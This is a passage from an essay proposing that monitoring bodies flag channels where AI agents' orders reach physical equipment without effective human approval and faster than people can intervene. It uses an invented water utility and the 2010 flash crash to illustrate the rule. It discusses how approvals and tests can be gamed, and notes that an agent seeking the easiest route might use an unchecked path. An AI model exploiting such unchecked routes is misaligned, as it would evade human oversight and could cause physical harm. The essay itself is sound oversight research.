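The same route must both require no approval and be too fast to stop. Suppose a supplier sells a part through its website without any approval but takes six weeks to deliver, while its overnight desk requires an engineer's signature. Each route meets only one of the conditions, so the channel is no cause for alarm if the engineer's check works.

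Dropping any of the conditions would produce useless alarms. A vending machine delivers within seconds and nobody approves the purchase, but it can't do much harm. An unapproved order for a large casting could be dangerous, but there would be months to cancel it.

The body has to decide beforehand what counts as serious harm and what share of planted bad orders an approval must catch to count as effective. A catch rate of 95% might be enough for spare parts but far too low where one missed order could kill people. Capacity affects the harm condition because a thousand devices can be dangerous even when one is not. The capacity formula gives the number completed before a halt.

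If a figure is missing, the verdict should be "unknown", since a blank entry is no evidence of safety. Driverless taxi fleets get this verdict because the public figures don't include how long it takes to halt a whole fleet. The GPT-5 experiments at Ginkgo are not a cause for alarm, even though they apparently lacked approvals, because the permitted ingredients could do little harm.

### An invented water company

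In this made-up example, a water company's agent can buy parts, order experiments from an outside laboratory, and control pumps and valves.

| | Buying parts | Outside laboratory | Pumps and valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect | A wrong part bursts a water main | Spoiled plates | A hospital's tank runs dry |
| Fewest informed approvals | 1, effective in tests | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest response window | 120 hours | 6 hours | 0.5 hours |
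| Stopping time | 48 hours | 24 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Margin | +72 hours | −18 hours | −1 hour |
| Daily capacity | 20 parts | 40 plates | 500 commands |
| Serious harm possible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Verdict | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

On average the company has about 42 hours to respond and needs about 24.5. But if the agent wrongly shuts off the hospital's supply, the tank is empty an hour before anyone can reopen the valve.

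The laboratory has a much worse margin than the valves, but this is not a concern because a late response would lose only some plates. Adding a hazardous ingredient to the permitted list could change that assessment, even if the laboratory's approvals and times stayed the same.

The company could fix the valve channel in several ways. A tank that holds two hours of water would make the margin half an hour. An alarm that rings the duty engineer directly might cut the stopping time to 20 minutes, leaving a margin of ten minutes. A software lock could require an engineer to confirm any command that would drain the tank. The lock is probably cheapest, but an administrator could remove it in an afternoon.

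### Why removable friction should count for less

A monitoring body takes readings at intervals, say every six months, and each verdict has to remain valid until the next reading. It should therefore calculate the margin twice, once with all of today's friction and once with only the friction that nobody could remove before the next reading. The second figure can be called the durable margin.

If the water company adds a 24-hour hold on valve commands, the response window grows from 0.5 to 24.5 hours and the margin becomes 23 hours. But if an administrator can switch the hold off in a minute, the durable margin is still minus one hour. The duty engineer needs the current margin, while the body needs the durable margin to decide whether it can rely on the channel until the next reading.

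Delays set by physics usually take longer to remove than holds set in software. Shortening a casting process means developing another process or buying new machines, which takes months and leaves traces that outsiders can see. Equipment such as tanks also has to be replaced one unit at a time. A software update can remove a hold from a thousand sites overnight, and switching it off leaves only a line in a private log.

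Physical delays can also disappear. Printing can replace casting, as it did for the Baker Hughes impeller, and a part already in stock doesn't need to be manufactured. The body should therefore count only the time taken by the fastest process that somebody already offers. Some delays set in software are hard to remove because both a law and a technical lock protect the setting. How long a delay would take to remove is therefore a better test than whether it is physical or digital. If the agent itself can change the setting, the body should not count the delay.

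### Early and late signs

Some changes open a fast route before anyone uses it.

| Early sign | Where it may appear | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| A changed default, such as approval prompts switched off | Release notes, configuration records | Fewest informed approvals |
| A repealed approval rule | Official journals, company handbooks | Fewest informed approvals, and what still enforces them |
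| A new machine interface, such as a supplier that accepts orders from software | Technical documentation | Routes and shortest time to effect |
| A wider standing authorisation | Purchasing rules, bank mandates | Possible harm and daily capacity |

Incidents and rising transaction shares are late signs because they appear only after a route is open and in use. A serious incident is strong evidence that a channel is unsafe, but it comes after the harm. An early sign, such as a new interface, is weaker evidence because many new interfaces never carry a dangerous order, so it should lead to a new measurement rather than an alarm.

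Hsu and colleagues include a similar mechanism in their proposal for banks. Each claim about an agent's reliability comes with a list of changes that void it, such as removing a critical control, permitting more consequential actions, or updating the model in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. They also suggest that a claim could lapse after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it. A channel's verdict could expire in the same way, so the operator would have to show that nothing has changed.

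Existing proposals to track AI automation mostly would measure it at an earlier stage, inside the companies that develop AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking how much code agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. These proposals came from a two-day workshop whose 20 participants agreed on two thresholds.

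A developer crosses one threshold when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The other threshold concerns agents that could rapidly improve AI systems until those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Rapidly" means, for example, within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

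These measurements track how capable AI systems are becoming, but not whether their orders can reach physical equipment. A developer could automate nearly all its research while every dangerous physical route kept an effective human approver, and a water company could remove its last human approval step for a mediocre agent. A monitoring body needs to measure both AI progress and the human steps that remain, since faster progress leaves less time to repair approval steps that are failing.

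Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The channel rule is meant as a trigger, which makes it harder to ignore but gives companies more reason to game it. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most of the safety practices they discuss take more than two years to prepare. If repairs to physical channels took as long, waiting for the first incident before starting them would leave the channels unrepaired for more than two years afterward. This is a good reason to follow early signs despite their higher rate of false alarms.

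### Where the data could come from

Operators' logs are the best source of data on approvals and stopping times within one company, but an agent's order usually passes through several companies, and each sees only its own part. If an agent identifier stayed with the order throughout, investigators could link the agent's log to the supplier's and the courier's. Payment tokens that mark agents' purchases could link the payment records, but not the machining or delivery records.

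The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, faced the same problem with orders that pass through several brokers and exchanges. It first proposed that each order carry one identifier throughout its life. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the final rule instead lets firms report in different ways, provided that a central database can link all of an order's events. This approach would probably suit AI agents too, because machine shops and couriers are unlikely to adopt one numbering system.

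Incident reports give stopping times under real conditions, but only for orders that somebody noticed. Drills and test orders have to fill the gap.

The source of each entry also matters. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between claims that an institution compiles from its own documents and settings, those it has tested, and those a qualified independent assessor has tested. They also label each entry as measured, taken from settings, taken from documents, attested by a named owner, or absent. A channel record could use the same labels. If the water company's manager attests that an engineer reads every valve command, but a test command goes through unread, the verdict should follow the test result.

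Requests alone are unlikely to produce the most important data, as Senator Markey's questions to driverless-vehicle companies showed. Sector regulators can compel reporting by making it a condition of a licence. The SEC's audit trail rule, for example, requires exchanges to report and to make their member brokers do the same. A legislature can go further by requiring reports in a new law or, in many countries, by summoning witnesses and documents.

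These powers leave gaps. Machine shops and couriers may not have a regulator that asks about agents, so their customers would have to demand notice in their contracts before these businesses automate an approval. Hsu and colleagues report that even in banking, US federal agencies issued guidance in April 2026 that excludes agents from model risk management. For systems that developers use only internally, Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments survey or interview technical staff, and say governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

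### What 60 test orders can show

Testers can place harmless wrong orders through an ordinary agent account and see whether an effective human check stops them. Suppose they place 60 representative orders and people stop every one. If a share *p* of such orders slips through in general, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^60

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of such orders slip through. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 tests and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If one order out of 60 slips through, the bound rises to nearly 8%.

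A 5% bound is not very reassuring for a busy channel. The water company's agent can send 500 valve commands in a day, and up to 25 of them could get past the check.

The bound also applies only to orders like those in the sample. Suppose one order in 200 normally takes a route with no check. A random sample of 60 has a 74% chance of missing that route, yet an agent that searches for the easiest way to finish its task could use it every time. The bound also assumes that the sampled orders are independent. Sixty orders sent to one clerk on one afternoon would reveal little about other clerks or other days.

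Random tests therefore need to be paired with a directed search, in which testers look for a route from the AI's decision to its physical effect that no human checks. If they find one, the minimum number of human steps is zero.

Test orders can do damage if handled carelessly. The approvers should not know about the test, but someone at each company should know and be able to halt it. Testers should not order hazardous material or let a wrong valve command reach a live network. This leaves the last physical steps partly untested, so testers have to estimate the response window for those steps using engineering calculations or a simulator.

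### Share trading before 6 May 2010

US share trading can serve as a test of the rule because the outcome is known. A trade is an entry in a record, so the test covers the rule's logic but not how quickly orders become physical effects.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices and share-index futures plunged and then rebounded, mostly within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes an automated program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts and how other trading programs reacted.

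Less than four months earlier, the SEC had published much of the information needed for the rule. Its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) before and after automation.

| NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the NYSE to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
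| Trades per day | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (to October) |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares (to October) |
| Share of trading volume that the NYSE executed itself | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |

In January 2010 the rule would have raised an alarm. Programs could send orders to automated exchanges without a person approving each one. Some exchanges published response times under a millisecond, far too short for anyone to notice a problem and act. Serious harm was plausible enough that the SEC asked for comments on systemic risks. The comment period ended on 21 April, 15 days before the crash.

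The fall in execution time did not change the verdict, because ten seconds was already too short for people to notice a bad order and stop it. The decisive change for these shares came in October 2006, when the NYSE opened its displayed prices to fully automated trading. Until then, people on the trading floor had handled most of this trading. The SEC attributes the change partly to a rule it adopted in 2005, which stopped protecting manually quoted prices. Before that, other markets were not supposed to trade at a worse price than one quoted on the floor, even if trading there meant waiting for a person.

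The repeal of a protection and a new machine interface were therefore public years before the crash. The automated share of trading was a much less useful indicator. The Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011) puts high-frequency trading at under 10% of US share trades at the start of the decade, and high-frequency firms at over 70% of exchange volume by 2011. The first figure is a share of all trades and the second a share of exchange volume only. Exchanges handled just 63.8% of all share volume in September 2009, so 70% of their volume could be as little as 45% of the total. The SEC also noted that high-frequency trading had no settled definition. An ordinary investor that sells through a program, as the seller of the 75,000 contracts did, would not count as a high-frequency firm.

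The rule can show that people would respond too late if something went wrong, but it can't predict when something will. Trading in shares listed on NASDAQ, another exchange, had been highly automated for more than a decade by 2010. The rule would have flagged those shares in the 1990s, and for years no crash of this kind followed. One crash also can't show how often the rule is wrong, because a rule that flagged every market would have passed the same test.

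#### What regulators could see

SEC staff had to piece together separate records from the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator. According to the SEC, staff could not practically follow an order from one market to another, and the records often did not identify the customer behind it. Another source covered only completed trades and did not show when they took place. No single database of orders and executions existed, according to SEC material on the later rule.

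Investigators took nearly five months to establish fully what had happened in a market crash that lasted minutes. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September.

The SEC proposed a combined audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*, a law firm's summary, links the rule to the crash. The proposal required real-time reports, but the rule the SEC adopted in 2012 gives firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Regulators can use data reported that late to investigate a crash but not to stop one. The SEC was still phasing in reporting by brokers in April 2020, according to a timeline on its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* page.

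A body that waited for complete data on agents might wait just as long. Meanwhile, it could learn a lot from published rules, technical documentation and a few test orders, just as anyone could have from the SEC's January 2010 release.

#### The friction that worked

Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the futures exchange CME, says that during the crash prices fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about 500 milliseconds as several participants sold 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. An automatic safeguard that was already in place then paused the market for five seconds so that other buyers and sellers could return.

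The five-second pause was too short for a person to understand a crash and decide what to do, so the human margin stayed negative. The pause reduced the possible harm by giving other traders, many of them programs, time to place new orders, but it did not add a human step.

Regulators afterwards added measures to slow trading. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that briefly halt trading when prices swing too far. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares if the price had moved by 10% within the previous five minutes. The pause lasted five minutes, long enough for people to look at the screen and telephone one another. Markets Media's *Regulation and Exchange Technology Putting Up Guardrails* also mentions bans on "stub quotes", placeholder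 prices so far from the market that nobody expected to trade at them, and on "naked" sponsored access, which let a broker's clients send orders to an exchange without passing the broker's own checks.

### Objections to the rule

#### Companies will add token approvals

Once a regulator publishes the rule, the cheapest way to pass may be to pay someone to click "approve", so the rule counts approvals only if the approver catches planted orders. Hsu and colleagues similarly propose that a bank classify an agent at a higher level of autonomy if approvals of its actions turn out to be reflexive.

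Tests can also be gamed. An approver who knows that somebody is planting bad orders may refuse anything unusual, which raises the catch rate but delays useful orders. The monitoring body should therefore also record refusals of harmless orders. A company could also describe a dangerous effect as two harmless ones, such as "part delivered" and "part installed". To prevent this, the monitoring body should write the list of effects itself and keep some of its test orders secret.

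#### The dangerous channel may be one that nobody measures

This objection is harder to answer, because a body will find it easiest to measure companies that keep good logs and welcome inspectors, and an agent's easiest route may be somewhere else. Working backwards from harms can help. For example, testers could list everything that could cause a hospital to lose its water, including equipment nobody thinks of as part of an AI system. They could also give an ordinary agent a budget and a harmless goal, and watch which routes it finds.

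Neither method can show that the list is complete, so a report that no channel has failed should name the channels examined and be read as covering only those.

#### False alarms are expensive

An unnecessary approval slows useful work, and people who have seen several false alarms may ignore the next one. Measurement also costs money. The SEC first estimated that its audit trail would cost about $4 billion to set up, though it later said the estimate might no longer apply to the less demanding rule it adopted.

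Suppose an effective approval step for the water company's valves costs €200,000 a year and would prevent a €50 million accident. The step pays for itself if the chance of that accident is above 0.4% a year. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but people can often tell whether it is nearer to one in ten or one in ten thousand. If it seems far below 0.4%, a cheaper remedy such as an alarm or a spending limit makes more sense.

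The channel can stay open after an alarm, but at a minimum people should stop counting on having time to respond and add protection that acts before the physical effect, either an interlock or a daily cap on how much the channel can do.

#### Society can put friction back

Share trading is good evidence for this objection, since exchanges and regulators slowed a market that had become too fast for people. The SEC had asked in January 2010 what would happen if exchanges processed orders in batches once a second. Other restrictions took much longer. In June 2014 the SEC's chairman was still working on a proposal to require unregistered high-frequency firms to register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*.

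Markets are also an unusually easy place to add friction. Each exchange matches orders on its own computers, so it can pause all its trading at once, and regulators already had authority over the exchanges. Nobody can stop a hundred workshops that each make part of an order from one place. Exchanges also cancelled the trades with the most extreme prices after the crash, but nobody can reverse a flood or a chemical release. The most important restrictions on markets came after the crash. That delay was tolerable because prices recovered the same afternoon, but for some physical harms the first incident could be the disaster that the friction was meant to prevent.

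An organisation should therefore count restored human steps only once they are in place and tested. If it plans to bring approvals back in an emergency, it should run a drill, measure how long the change takes to reach every agent, and include that delay in its stopping time.
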